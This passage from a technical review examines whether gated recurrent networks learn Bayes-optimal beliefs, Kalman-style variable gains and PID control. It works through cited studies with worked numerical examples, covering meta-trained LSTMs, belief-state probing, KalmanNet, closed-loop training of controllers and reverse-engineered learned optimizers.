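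Heads then tails gives the same counts as tails then heads, but a predictor reaches the same prediction after both only if its gain falls at the right rate. The optimal gain is $1/(t+3)$, where $t$ is the number of earlier tosses. Each toss moves the prediction by this fraction of the gap between the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails) and the previous prediction. Starting from 1/2, heads moves the prediction to 2/3 and tails returns it to 1/2. In the opposite order, the prediction moves to 1/3 and then back to 1/2. With a fixed gain of 0.2, it would end at 0.48 after heads then tails and 0.52 after tails then heads, because the later toss would count for more.

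Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on sequences of ten tosses and plotted its state along the two directions in which the state varied most. The states formed a lattice that closely resembled the diagram of the ideal predictor, in which paths split with each toss and rejoin when the counts match. But the training objective doesn't force different histories with the same counts into exactly the same state, and networks with different starting weights can learn different state machines.

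### Translating between an LSTM and an optimal agent

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, measured the similarity on 14 tasks with known optimal solutions. In ten of them, an LSTM predicted the next draw from a distribution with a hidden parameter, such as a biased coin, a three-sided die or a Gaussian with an unknown mean. In the other four, bandit tasks, it chose repeatedly between two levers with unknown payoffs. Each sequence lasted 20 steps. The researchers trained ten networks for each task, with 32 LSTM units per network for prediction and 256 for the bandits.

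One of the Gaussian tasks is the thermometer problem with some prior knowledge. The mean comes from a distribution with variance 1, and the readings have a noise variance of 1. The optimal gain is then $1/(n+1)$, so it falls from 1/2 for the first reading to 1/20 for the nineteenth, the last one before the final prediction. In the other Gaussian task, the noise variance is 1/5, and the gain falls from 5/6 to about 1/19.

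The trained LSTMs behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents in all 14 tasks. In the Gaussian tasks, their effective gain must therefore have closely followed the optimal gain as it fell, which a fixed gate could not do. In plots of the learned behavior, the LSTMs also kept working for 30 steps, although they were trained on only 20.

Two systems can behave alike and still work differently inside, so Mikulik and colleagues used a test from computer science. One state machine simulates another if some map from the second machine's states to the first's preserves every transition and output. If each machine simulates the other, they perform the same computation.

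They applied an approximate version of this test:

1. They gave an LSTM and the optimal agent the same inputs and recorded both systems' states.
2. They reduced the LSTM's cell and hidden states to the few directions with the most variation, using as many directions as the optimal agent has numbers in its state. These two to four directions captured 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks.
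3. They trained a small network to translate the LSTM's states into the optimal agent's, and another to translate in the opposite direction.
4. On 500 new sequences, they measured how far the translated states were from the real ones, and how much the output changed when a translated state produced it.

The test covers transitions only indirectly. It compares states at matching steps of the same sequence, but it doesn't put a translated state into the other system and run that system from there.

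Translation from the LSTM to the optimal agent worked very well for both states and outputs, so the LSTM's state contains the information that the optimal agent uses. In the opposite direction, the translated states were usually close, but the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the LSTMs store more information than necessary. For example, an LSTM may end up in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads. The optimal agent ends up in the same state after both, so no translation can turn that state into both of the LSTM's.

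The method may also have contributed to the mismatch. When translating into an LSTM state, Mikulik and colleagues set every direction outside the main few to its average value, which could produce a state that the network never reaches. This possible problem affects the part of the test that intervenes on the LSTM.

In the bandit tasks, state translation worked well even for untrained networks. A large random network tends to map each history to a different state, so a flexible enough translator can recover the counts from that state. Accurate state translation is therefore weak evidence on its own, for the same reason that a successful probe is, and the outputs also have to match.

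Even if an LSTM matched the optimal agent perfectly, that would not show whether it computes a prediction error. In the coin task, the optimal agent only adds 1 to a count, so an LSTM that performs the same computation doesn't need to subtract a prediction from an observation.

### Information about beliefs

When a network acts in the world, what is hidden may be the situation it is in. The optimal summary of the past is then the belief state $b$, the probability of each possible situation. After an action $a$ and an observation $o$, the new belief is

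$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s')\,\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)$$

where the symbol $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The sum predicts what the action will do, and the factor in front corrects the prediction with the new evidence.

This correction multiplies the current odds by a factor that depends on the evidence, whereas the Kalman filter's correction subtracts the predicted observation from the actual one. Suppose a tiger is behind one of two doors, and listening gives the right answer 80% of the time. Hearing the tiger on the left raises the probability of "left" from 0.5 to 0.8, and a second sound from the left raises it to 0.94. A sound from the right then lowers it back to 0.8. Each sound multiplies or divides the odds by 4, which adds or subtracts 1.39 in log odds. A network could therefore track this belief by addition alone, much as the sentiment networks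 tracked their totals. If the tiger changes doors with a probability of 0.1 at each step, the network also has to move its estimate back toward 0.5 between sounds, for example from 0.8 to 0.74.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tests whether networks learn to store beliefs when trained only to act. Lambrechts and colleagues trained five gated designs: LSTMs, GRUs, minimal gated units and two kinds of bistable cell, which can hold either of two stable values. The networks learned to predict the future reward of each action from past observations and actions, and never received the belief. During training, the researchers estimated the mutual information between the hidden state and the belief, which measures how many bits of information one gives about the other.

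In the simplest task, an agent sees a sign at the start of a 50-step corridor and must remember it to turn the right way at the end. The belief contains at most 6.67 bits, and the best networks reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information with it. Reward and mutual information had a correlation of 0.82 across networks and stages of training. No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum reward, and the LSTMs scored lower on both measures.

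This maze tests memory more than estimation, because a perfect agent always knows where it is. Only one of the 6.67 bits concerns the sign, and the rest concern the position in the corridor. A network that had forgotten the sign could still have 5.67 bits, so the total doesn't reliably show whether a network has kept the information it needs.

The Mountain Hike task comes closer to estimation. The agent moves across a map in noisy steps and observes only a noisy altitude, so it has to infer its position. The correlation between reward and mutual information was 0.59. In a harder version, where the agent also starts out facing an unknown direction, the correlation was 0.60, and reward rose sharply as mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

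Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. As training went on, the GRUs' hidden states shared more information with beliefs about the useful variables and less with beliefs about the useless ones. Both trends continued long after the GRUs had learned the best policy for the maze. But with four useless variables, the GRU's state still contained more information about them than about the maze, partly because there was much more to know about them.

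These results are good evidence that gated networks learn to retain the information in a belief. But mutual information doesn't depend on the format in which a network stores that information, so measuring it can't show how the network updates its belief.

### Acting well without a compact belief

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the two-way translation test to agents that had to learn about a new situation in each episode. The agents' recurrent networks were ungated and had 256 tanh units. A narrow layer of 4 to 16 numbers, the bottleneck, connected the recurrent network to the part that chose actions.

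When trained only on reward, the agents scored close to optimal on several tasks, including two-lever bandits and the easier versions of the tiger problem, but their internal states differed from the optimal belief. The mismatch was largest when translating from the belief to the agent's state, as one would expect if the state contained extra details about the past.

Kuo and colleagues then trained the recurrent network and bottleneck to predict the next observation and reward instead, and used the reward to train only the part that chose actions. They also penalized the bottleneck for moving away from its previous distribution. The bottleneck now matched the optimal belief more closely on every task. The recurrent layer still did not, so the compact belief was in the bottleneck, not the hidden state.

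Prediction also helped on harder tasks. One bandit had 11 levers, and the payout of the last lever indicated which of the others was best. Agents trained only on reward learned to pull it first but didn't use the information consistently, while the predictive agents learned the optimal policy. In another test, agents trained on a moving tiger with sounds that were 70% reliable were then given sounds that were 80% reliable. The predictive agents scored −15.9 on average and the others −25.6.

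The match with the belief seems to come mostly from the predictive objective, since also training the recurrent network on the reward didn't consistently improve it. Removing the penalty on the bottleneck made the match worse on most tasks, so the penalty probably helped too.

These agents are trained with "predictive coding", which here means that prediction error is part of the training loss. The agents don't use prediction errors to correct themselves as they run. The layers that make the predictions send nothing back to the recurrent network, so removing them after training wouldn't change any of the agents' actions. In neuroscience, the term instead refers to the theory that the brain continually predicts its sensory input and updates its internal model.

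### GRUs small enough to plot

Extra history also affects the behavior of gated networks. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, trained an LSTM agent with 48 units on a task in which each of two choices usually leads to one of two places. One place gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. The LSTM averaged 0.64 rewards per trial, compared with 0.68 for an agent given the correct action and 0.5 for chance.

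The LSTM's preferences changed much like those of a Bayesian agent that tracks which place is better. The Bayesian agent's current preference and the latest outcome fully determine how much its preference changes, but in the LSTM the same preference and outcome could lead to different changes, depending on earlier inputs.

It is hard to see where this dependence comes from in a network with 48 units. Most of the study used far smaller GRUs for a different purpose, to model how an animal learns. Ji-An and colleagues trained GRUs with one to four units to predict the choices of individual monkeys, rats and mice, and somewhat larger ones to predict people's choices. The training didn't reward these networks for earning anything.

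In one task, monkeys chose between two actions that paid out with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the probabilities swapped without warning. With one unit, the model's whole state comes down to a single number, the log odds $L$ of choosing the first action. Ji-An and colleagues plotted how much $L$ changes, $\Delta L$, against its current value. They drew one curve for each combination of action and outcome, and the four curves together describe everything the model can do. (For the one-unit models of animals, they used a modified GRU with separate weights for each combination.)

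The plots can distinguish between theories of learning. In a standard reinforcement learning model, the value $Q$ of the chosen action changes by

$$\Delta Q = \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$ is a constant learning rate. The term in brackets is an explicit prediction error, so a reward for an action with a low value causes a large change. In a Bayesian model that is already confident that the other action is better, the same reward causes only a small change. An accumulator that merely added up rewards would change by the same amount every time, which would make each curve a flat line.

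The one-unit GRU fitted to a monkey's choices behaved more like the reinforcement learning model. Unexpected rewards changed the preference a lot, and unrewarded choices moved it toward indifference. But the curves were bent, which means that the learning rate was not constant. Ji-An and colleagues define the effective learning rate as

$$\alpha(L) = \frac{\Delta L}{L^* - L}$$

where $L^*$ is the preference at which the model would settle if the same choice and outcome kept recurring. Suppose $L^*$ is 3. If the preference rises by 1 from −2, the effective learning rate is 0.2, and if it rises by 0.8 from 1, the rate is 0.4.

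This is a variable gain that acts on a gap, as in a Kalman filter. The formula alone is weak evidence, as is the GRU's own update equation. The curves are better evidence, because they could have been flat or had the Bayesian shape instead. Still, $L^*$ is where the state would come to rest, and the network may not represent it anywhere.

In two-unit GRUs, after an unrewarded choice, the value of the chosen action drifted toward the value of the other action instead of toward zero. The standard models lacked this rule. When Ji-An and colleagues added it to a reinforcement learning model, the model predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the GRU did. The rule uses the difference between two stored values, neither of which is a new observation.

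The small GRUs predicted choices better than classical models with the same number of changing variables. GRUs with one or two units had 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while the classical models had 2 to 10, so Ji-An and colleagues tested all the models on choices they had not used for fitting. They also fitted GRUs to simulated agents with known strategies. The GRUs predicted those agents' choices as well as the true models did, so the method can reproduce both reinforcement learning and Bayesian behavior.

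### Filters with a built-in correction

Some systems contain both a gated network and a prediction error because a designer built the error in. *KalmanNet* (2021) describes a Kalman filter in which a GRU supplies the gain. The filter otherwise predicts and corrects as usual, using the designer's model of the system.

An ordinary Kalman filter calculates its gain from covariance matrices, which describe how uncertain its predictions and readings are. KalmanNet doesn't maintain these matrices, and *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics* (2025) notes that this makes it suitable for complicated noise that changes over time. *Adaptive Learned State Estimation based on KalmanNet* (2026) explains that training compares the final estimate with the true state and never gives the GRU a correct gain to copy. The GRU therefore learns whatever gain makes the estimates accurate.

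As in the thermometer example, the GRU here has to make the gain depend on the history. In the simpler version of *KalmanNet*, nothing forces the hidden state to correspond to the covariances that the ordinary filter would track. Another version uses a chain of three GRUs, one for each covariance. This division suggests what each GRU should represent, but one would have to check whether the trained GRUs do.

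KalmanNet passes the first test for feedback control by design, because it represents an error explicitly. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that an ordinary GRU would learn to compute one. The same is true of Blind-KalmanNet, from *Neural Kalman Filtering for Unknown Dynamics* (2026), which learns more of the filter. One GRU-based network produces the gain and a second produces the matrix that predicts the next state, so the designer doesn't need to know how the system changes over time. But the designer still writes the step that subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one.

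## Can recurrent networks learn proportional, integral and derivative control?

A recurrent network that controls a machine has to compute actions from its memory, as a PID controller does. Some recurrent networks can represent a PID controller exactly, but training doesn't necessarily produce one.

### A PID controller written as a recurrent network

A digital controller works in time steps of length $\Delta$. It replaces the integral of the error with a running sum and the derivative with the difference between the last two errors:

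$$I_t = I_{t-1} + \Delta e_t, \qquad u_t = K_p e_t + K_i I_t + K_d\,\frac{e_t - e_{t-1}}{\Delta}$$

Between steps, this controller needs to remember only two numbers, the running sum and the last error. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write it as a linear recurrent network whose state $s$ contains those two numbers:

$$s_t = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{bmatrix} s_{t-1} + \begin{bmatrix}\Delta\\ 1\end{bmatrix} e_t, \qquad u_t = \begin{bmatrix} K_i & -\dfrac{K_d}{\Delta}\end{bmatrix} s_{t-1} + \Big(K_p + \Delta K_i + \frac{K_d}{\Delta}\Big)\,e_t$$

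The first number has a self-connection of weight 1, like the constant error carousel, so it accumulates the errors. The second has a self-connection of weight 0, so each new error overwrites the last one. The three output weights determine the three gains, and vice versa.

Suppose the gains are $K_p = 2$, $K_i = 0.5$ and $K_d = 1$, the time step is 1, and the state starts at zero. The output weights are then 0.5 on the stored sum of errors, −1 on the last error and 3.5 on the current error. If the first error is 1, the network outputs 3.5 and stores 1 as both the sum and the last error. If the next error is 0.4, it outputs 0.5 − 1 + 1.4 = 0.9. The textbook formula gives the same output, 0.8 + 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.9.

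Control engineers have long known this form of the PID controller, and Félix-Arredondo and colleagues don't present it as new. They ran the network and a textbook PID controller on eight simulated plants, including an inverted pendulum and a pair of coupled tanks, and the results agreed to about 13 decimal places.

The example shows why PID control can be hard to recognize inside a trained network. No number in this network's state equals the derivative term. In the simulations, its output was a sum of terms that were about ten times larger than the proportional, integral and derivative terms and mostly canceled one another. The network also receives the error as an input, so the measurement is subtracted from the reference outside the network.

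### Why an LSTM can't match it forever

An LSTM usually produces its output as a weighted sum of its hidden state, $u_t = W h_t + b$. Every entry of the hidden state is a gate value times a tanh, so it lies between −1 and 1. The output therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the bias:

$$|u_t| \le \sum_j |W_j| + |b|$$

An integral term has no such limit. Suppose a controller has only an integral term, with a gain of 0.5, the error stays at 1, and the time step is 1. Starting from an empty sum, the required output at step $t$ is $0.5(t+1)$. If the LSTM's weights limit its output to 10, the required output first exceeds that limit at step 20, when it reaches 10.5. Larger weights can raise the limit, but the required output still eventually exceeds it. The same proof covers a GRU that starts at zero and an ungated tanh network, because their hidden states have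 the same bounds.

An LSTM's cell state can keep growing, but the tanh between the cell and the output bounds the value that reaches the output layer. Connecting the output layer directly to the cell state would avoid this bound, but the network would no longer be a standard LSTM.

Félix-Arredondo and colleagues point out that the result has a narrow scope, because training horizons are finite and large enough weights can cover any fixed horizon. Real actuators also saturate (a valve can't open further than fully open), so no controller can apply an unlimited action. The practical question is whether the cell state learns to integrate. They trained small LSTMs (8 or 32 units) to reproduce the accumulated error, and report that an LSTM can learn the integral over the horizons on which it is trained. Those networks had the correct integral as a training target, which a network that learns from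 a plant doesn't have.

The bound also doesn't prevent an LSTM from removing a lasting offset. Suppose a cell accumulates the error and the output is a squashed version of the cell's content. Then, as in ordinary integral control, the loop can settle only at zero error, provided the action the plant needs is within the output's range.

A leak is a bigger problem, and a gated cell always has one because its sigmoid forget gate never quite reaches 1. Suppose the cell has to hold 0.5 to keep a room warm, and each step adds 0.1 times the error. With a forget gate of 0.999, the cell loses 0.0005 per step, so it needs a lasting error of 0.005 to replace the loss. With a gate of 0.99, the lasting error is 0.05. A gated network can therefore approximate integral action, and the approximation improves as its gate gets closer to 1.

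### Learning the gains when the structure is given

Once the two-number memory is in place, gradient descent can find good gains without a PID controller to imitate. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues drew random states of a plant, let the network act for one step, and penalized the next state and the size of the action. This penalty is quadratic in the three gains, so gradient descent reaches the one best set of gains from any starting point. However, computing the exact gradient requires knowing how strongly an action affects the plant.

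The objective function determines whether the optimized controller uses integral action. In one example, where the controller pushes a mass along a line with a slight nonlinearity, the best proportional, integral and derivative gains were 1/2, 1/22 and 6/11. The integral gain was above zero only because the objective also penalized the accumulated error. If it had penalized only the next error, the best integral gain would have been zero, because the next error doesn't depend on the accumulated error.

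Learning can also be slow even when the network can represent the right controller. On six simulated plants, gradient descent took at most 156 iterations when it adjusted the gains, but at least 35,668 when it adjusted the network's output weights. Both sets of parameters describe the same controllers, but the output weights contain the derivative gain divided by the time step. When the time step is short, these weights are large numbers that nearly cancel, and gradient descent works poorly on such combinations.

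In a longer test, Félix-Arredondo and colleagues added an ungated network of eight tanh units to a practical PID controller and trained both over episodes of 1,000 steps. Halfway through each episode, they introduced a constant disturbance, which integral action can correct. The baseline was a PID controller tuned by a very large search. When training started from that tuned controller, the combination lowered the cost by 3.5%, 3.5% and 1.9% on three families of plants. When training started from arbitrary gains, it lowered the cost by 3.7% on the linear family but raised it by 14% and 3% on the two nonlinear ones.

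Part of the improvement came from further tuning of the PID controller. In a follow-up comparison, training the PID part alone reproduced 30%, 22% and 87% of the gain. The researchers had planned to include LSTM controllers without a built-in PID part but dropped them to save computation, so the experiment doesn't show how an LSTM would have performed alone.

### How a network learns to steer a mass

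Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, gave a network no such structure. They trained an ungated network of 100 tanh units to bring a mass to rest at position zero. The mass has position $x$ and velocity $v$, and the network applies a force $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t + u_t$$

The network receives only the position. Each episode lasts 50 steps and starts with a random position and velocity between −2 and 2. The loss is the average of $x^2 + v^2$. The network learned in three stages.

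In the first stage the loss fell quickly as the network learned to push against the position, which is proportional control. The recurrent weights barely changed, so ignoring them gives a good approximation of the force, $u_t = s\,x_t$, where $s$ is the overlap between the network's input and output weights.

To see whether this policy is stable, suppose the position and velocity are both multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step. The first equation then gives $v = (\lambda - 1)x$, and the second gives $(\lambda - 1)v = s\,x$. Combining them gives $(\lambda - 1)^2 = s$, so the eigenvalues are

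$$\lambda = 1 \pm \sqrt{s}$$

When $s$ is negative, the square root is imaginary, so the mass oscillates and the eigenvalues have size $\sqrt{1 + |s|}$. With $s = -0.04$, they are $1 \pm 0.2i$, with size 1.02. Each oscillation takes about 32 steps, and the amplitude grows by 2% per step.

| $s$ | Eigenvalues | Growth over 50 steps | What the mass does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1.2 and 0.8 | about 9,100-fold | runs away from the target |
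| 0 | 1 and 1 | none | drifts at constant speed |
| −0.04 | 1 ± 0.2i | 2.7-fold | oscillates more and more widely |
| −0.25 | 1 ± 0.5i | about 265-fold | oscillates out of control |

No value of $s$ makes the loop stable, and a stronger correction makes the instability worse. The force passes the test of opposing the error, but because it depends only on position, the mass is moving fast when it reaches the target and overshoots.

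Even a weak correction limits the drift over 50 steps. A mass that starts at zero with a velocity of 1 drifts to position 50 if the network does nothing. With $s = -0.04$ it swings no further than about 11. The loss also rises much faster for positive $s$ than for negative $s$, so training settled on small negative values. Ger and Barak show that the best value approaches zero as the episodes get longer.

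### Velocity makes the loop stable

In the second stage the loss hardly improved for a long time while the recurrent weights changed. To stabilize the mass, the network has to slow it down before it arrives, which requires information about its velocity. If the force is $u = -k_1 x - k_2 v$, the same calculation as before gives

$$\lambda^2 - (2 - k_2)\lambda + (1 - k_2 + k_1) = 0$$

When the mass oscillates, both eigenvalues have magnitude $\sqrt{1 - k_2 + k_1}$, so the oscillations die away only if $k_2$ is greater than $k_1$. With $k_1 = 0.04$ and $k_2 = 0.1$, the magnitude is about 0.97, and an oscillation shrinks to about a fifth of its initial amplitude in 50 steps.

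The second gain is derivative control because it acts on the position's rate of change. The network never receives the velocity, but can compute it from successive positions if it stores the earlier one. Ger and Barak estimated both gains throughout training by fitting the network's force to the mass's true position and velocity. The loss began to fall again just as the fitted gains entered the stable region.

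That fit describes the network's behavior but not its internal code. The eigenvalues provide stronger evidence. A linear controller that reacts only to the current position can't stabilize this mass, so a network that stabilizes it must be using its memory. In the third stage, the network's output weights grew, and it learned to bring the mass to the target quickly without oscillation.

The long second stage comes from a conflict between short-term and long-term control. Ger and Barak analyzed this conflict in a simple case, a linear network with a rank-one recurrent weight matrix. Changes that reduced the error in the first few steps made the eigenvalues larger, but long-term stability required smaller ones. When they trained networks from the same starting point with episodes of different lengths, short episodes moved the eigenvalues away from stability and long ones moved them toward it,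 as the theory predicted.

The experiment shows how proportional and derivative control can emerge, but not integral control. Ger and Barak describe the network as learning proportional control before PID, but the task had no lasting disturbance for an integral term to remove, so the mass needed no force once it was at rest on the target. The target also stayed at zero, so the measured position was always the negative of the error. A network that compares a measurement with a reference would therefore behave just like one that only reacts to position.

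### The same network trained outside the loop

Ger and Barak also trained an identical network, the student, in an open loop. It received random positions, unrelated to the forces it had produced, and learned to produce the same forces as a teacher network that had already learned to control the mass. The researchers periodically tested the student on the real task.

At first the two kinds of training gave similar results. Then the open-loop student became much worse at controlling the mass while its imitation of the teacher kept improving, and it recovered only later. Over all of training, its imitation error fell by a factor of about 10, while its error in controlling the mass fell by a factor of about 10,000.

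A small error in the force can make the loop unstable. Suppose the teacher uses $k_1 = 0.04$ and $k_2 = 0.05$, and the student has learned the same $k_1$ but $k_2 = 0.03$. At a velocity of 1, their forces differ by only 0.02, but over 500 steps the teacher's oscillations shrink to 8% of their original size while the student's grow twelvefold. The imitation loss penalizes this error no more than any other difference of 0.02, and it doesn't stop the output weights from growing before the network has learned to use velocity. Training in the closed loop penalizes the resulting oscillations, which is why the output weights stayed small under that training until the recurrent weights had changed.

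The researchers found similar stages in a harder task, where an ungated network had to make a cursor follow a target whose motion was the sum of four sine waves. The reference moves in this task, so the network had to do more than return the cursor to a fixed position. It learned the slowest wave first and then the others one at a time, and the loss fell in steps. While learning the second wave, it temporarily got worse at the first. People who practiced a similar task with mirror-reversed controls also learned slow movements before fast ones.

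### A fixed point near the goal

Attractors can also form during closed-loop training, but they are not necessarily reference values. In *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024) trained ungated tanh networks of 64 units to balance an inverted pendulum. One version received only the pendulum's angle, and another also received its angular velocity. In both, the boundary between pushing one way and pushing the other became sharper with training.

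In the version that received only the angle, the network's states came to form a ring, which suits a quantity that repeats after a full turn. A stable fixed point appeared early and gradually moved to the part of the ring that represented the upright position. An unstable fixed point appeared later, at the part that represented the pendulum hanging down. The physical pendulum, by contrast, is stable when hanging and unstable when upright.

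Across five training runs, the networks earned more reward when the stable fixed point was closer to upright. This could mean the fixed point acts as a reference, but both quantities improve with training, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other. To test whether it acts as a reference, an experimenter could shift the fixed point in a trained network and see whether the pendulum's resting angle shifts correspondingly.

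Huang and colleagues also measured how long the network retained its inputs. The longest time constants rose and then fell during training. The researchers interpret this as the network gathering information broadly and then keeping only what matters. Balancing a pendulum requires an estimate of its current motion, not a long history, so there was little reason for slow modes to persist. An integrator needs a slow mode, the same kind of marginally stable direction that held the running total in the sentiment networks.

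### Why learned controllers stop short of the target

Integral action matters most when the controlled quantity settles near the reference but not on it. This gap, called the steady-state error, is common in controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to earn more reward.

One reason is that the reward hardly changes when a small error remains. Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024), in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*, trained a feedforward network, which has no memory of its own, to keep a simulated car at a set distance behind another. The penalty grew with the square of the distance error. The trained controller settled 0.27 meters from the correct distance, where the distance penalty was about 1/340 of its value at the start of an episode, when the car was 5 meters off. Holding that error for all 600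 steps would add only about 0.065 to a total penalty of roughly 9.2.

Wang and colleagues reduced the error to less than 0.01 meters by adding a penalty on accumulated error late in the episode. A penalty on the absolute error reduced it further, to 0.003 meters, but made the acceleration jerky. None of these controllers has integral action, because the accumulated error is part of the reward during training and the trained network has no memory to accumulate it in. The network has learned a more accurate response to its current inputs. The car in front drove at a constant speed, so the experiment doesn't show how the controller would handle a lasting disturbance that it hadn't encountered in training.

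Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, put the integrator in the controller instead. They gave a feedforward network two outputs for every action. The first goes directly to the plant. The second goes to an accumulator, and the plant receives the sum of the two:

$$u_t = u_t^{P} + T \sum_{j \le t} u_j^{I}$$

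where $T$ is a fixed weight. When the action reaches its limit, the accumulator partly empties, so it doesn't keep filling with corrections that the actuator can't apply.

This reduced the steady-state error by up to 52% when controlling the voltage of a power grid and the current in a motor. Some error remained, probably because the accumulator adds up the network's second output and not the error itself. The loop can settle wherever that output is zero, even if the error there is, for example, 0.01.

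Weber and colleagues call a recurrent network or LSTM the "obvious" alternative to a hand-built integrator, but they rejected it because such networks fit poorly with the leading training algorithms. The use of hand-built integrators is therefore not evidence that recurrent networks fail to learn integral action. At least one recurrent drone policy holds its altitude without an offset under an added load, although this result alone doesn't show how it does so.

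### Integral action that worked only in simulation

The clearest failure of learned integral action occurred on a real aircraft, but the controller wasn't recurrent. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a policy in simulation to control the roll and pitch of a small fixed-wing drone, then flew it outdoors. The policy applied a convolution (a set of learned weighted sums over time) to its last 10 measurements, which covered a fifth of a second. The researchers had found that this performed about as well as a recurrent network and was simpler.

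The policy received the roll and pitch errors directly, along with an accumulated version of each from a hand-built leaky integrator:

$$I_t = 0.99\,I_{t-1} + e_t$$

In simulation, the policy learned to use the accumulated errors to counter disturbances and had no consistent steady-state error. In flight, it followed the pilot's commands closely but settled with a consistent offset. A standard PID autopilot performed similarly during maneuvers but did not leave the same kind of offset.

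The leak can explain part of this. Under a constant error $e$, the accumulator settles at $100e$, and when the error is zero, it decays to zero. The accumulator can therefore hold the control surfaces at a new angle only while some error remains. The policy could have learned the right angle for the conditions in simulation, but the real aircraft needed a different one.

Bøhn and colleagues tried removing the integrator's leak, slowing it, using a separate integrator with learned gains, changing the rewards, and training with added disturbances. Some of these changes reduced the offset, but none eliminated it. They suggest that the policy had fitted the simulator too closely. Errors were larger in flight, so the network's tanh functions may have saturated and stopped passing on further increases in the accumulated error. If so, their bounded response caused a practical problem long before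 any integral grew without limit.

The main reward also did little to encourage precision. It was at its maximum whenever the error was below 3 degrees, so a 2-degree offset did not reduce it.

Correcting the policy from outside did work. When the researchers estimated the offset and added it to the reference, the aircraft settled at the right angle. An integrator in an outer loop could do this automatically. In other flights, the autopilot's navigation system also compensated for the offset, though no one had planned this, because it kept adjusting the commanded angles until the aircraft was on course.

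### Networks that correct the parameters of another model

A learned optimizer is a recurrent network that trains another model. At each step it receives the gradient of that model's loss with respect to one parameter and outputs a change to the parameter. The change affects the next gradient, so the optimizer and the model form a closed loop.

The gradient serves as an error signal. For a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}a(x - x^*)^2$, it is $a(x - x^*)$, which is proportional to the distance between the parameter $x$ and its best value $x^*$. The optimizer never receives $x^*$. (During the optimizer's own training, "error" has its other meaning, the loss that sets the optimizer's weights.)

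Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, used a GRU with a linear readout as the optimizer. The same GRU handled every parameter, but kept a separate hidden state for each:

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, g_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = x_k + w^\top h_{k+1}$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient and $w$ contains the readout weights. The parameter adds up everything the GRU outputs, so the arrangement resembles the accumulator that Weber and colleagues attached to their controller. It comes to rest only when the output is zero.

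The researchers trained a separate optimizer for each of four tasks: linear regression, the Rosenbrock function (a standard test function with a curved valley), a small classification problem, and handwritten digit recognition. Each optimizer had a lower average loss over a run than three standard methods, whose settings the researchers chose from 2,500 candidates per task.

### Momentum as an eigenvalue

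Ordinary gradient descent changes a parameter in proportion to the current gradient. Momentum is a common improvement that keeps a decaying sum of past gradients, called the velocity:

$$v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k$$

When $\beta = 0.9$, the velocity grows to ten times $\alpha g$ if the gradient is constant, but stays at about half of $\alpha g$ if the gradient changes sign at every step. Momentum therefore speeds up steady progress and damps back-and-forth motion. In control terms, momentum is a leaky integral of the error.

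The GRU shows momentum when it is linearized near a point that stays fixed when the input gradient is zero, as in the analysis of the sentiment networks, even though it has no variable called velocity. The component of the state along each eigenvector of the Jacobian, $v_k$, follows $v_{k+1} = \beta v_k + \alpha g_k$ plus a constant, where $g_k$ is the gradient, $\beta$ is the eigenvalue and $\alpha$ depends on how strongly the gradient drives that direction. The GRU therefore has one form of momentum per eigenvalue, though most may contribute little.

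This description is useful only if the optimizer works near a fixed point. It did on the first three tasks. The GRU's state converged to the same point whatever problem it was solving, and one or two eigenvalues accounted for most of its behavior. Moving the state along the main direction shifted the output up or down by the same amount for every gradient, just as changing the velocity does in ordinary momentum.

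The best evidence comes from a GRU at an earlier stage of training on linear regression. One eigenvalue stood apart from the rest. It matched the best value of $\beta$ for that task, and the corresponding learning rate matched the best learning rate. When Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran only the direction associated with this eigenvalue, the reduced system behaved almost exactly like the full GRU. With further training, the GRU began to outperform momentum.

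### How clipping and step-size schedules arise

To see what else the optimizers had learned, the researchers fixed the GRU's state, varied the gradient and plotted the output. The slope of this curve at zero gradient is the effective learning rate.

The curve was straight for small gradients and flattened for large ones. Engineers often impose such a limit by hand, called gradient clipping, to stop one extreme gradient from ruining a training run. A GRU's bounded hidden state guarantees a limit on the output, but training determined whether that limit had much effect. On linear regression, almost all gradients fell on the straight part of the curve. On the Rosenbrock function, which is very steep outside its valley, more of them fell on the flat part. In the optimizer for handwritten digits, larger gradients produced smaller changes beyond a certain size, and the researchers couldn't explain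 what purpose this served.

A step-size schedule changes the learning rate as training proceeds, often by raising it at first and lowering it later. Two of the optimizers, for linear regression and digits, learned such a schedule. The GRU starts away from its fixed point, and its state moves toward that point even if every gradient is zero. As the state moves, the slope of the output curve changes, which changes the learning rate. The path is perpendicular to the readout weights, so the movement itself doesn't change the parameter. This part of the optimizer is open-loop control, like a heater on a timer, because it depends on the number of steps and not on the gradients.

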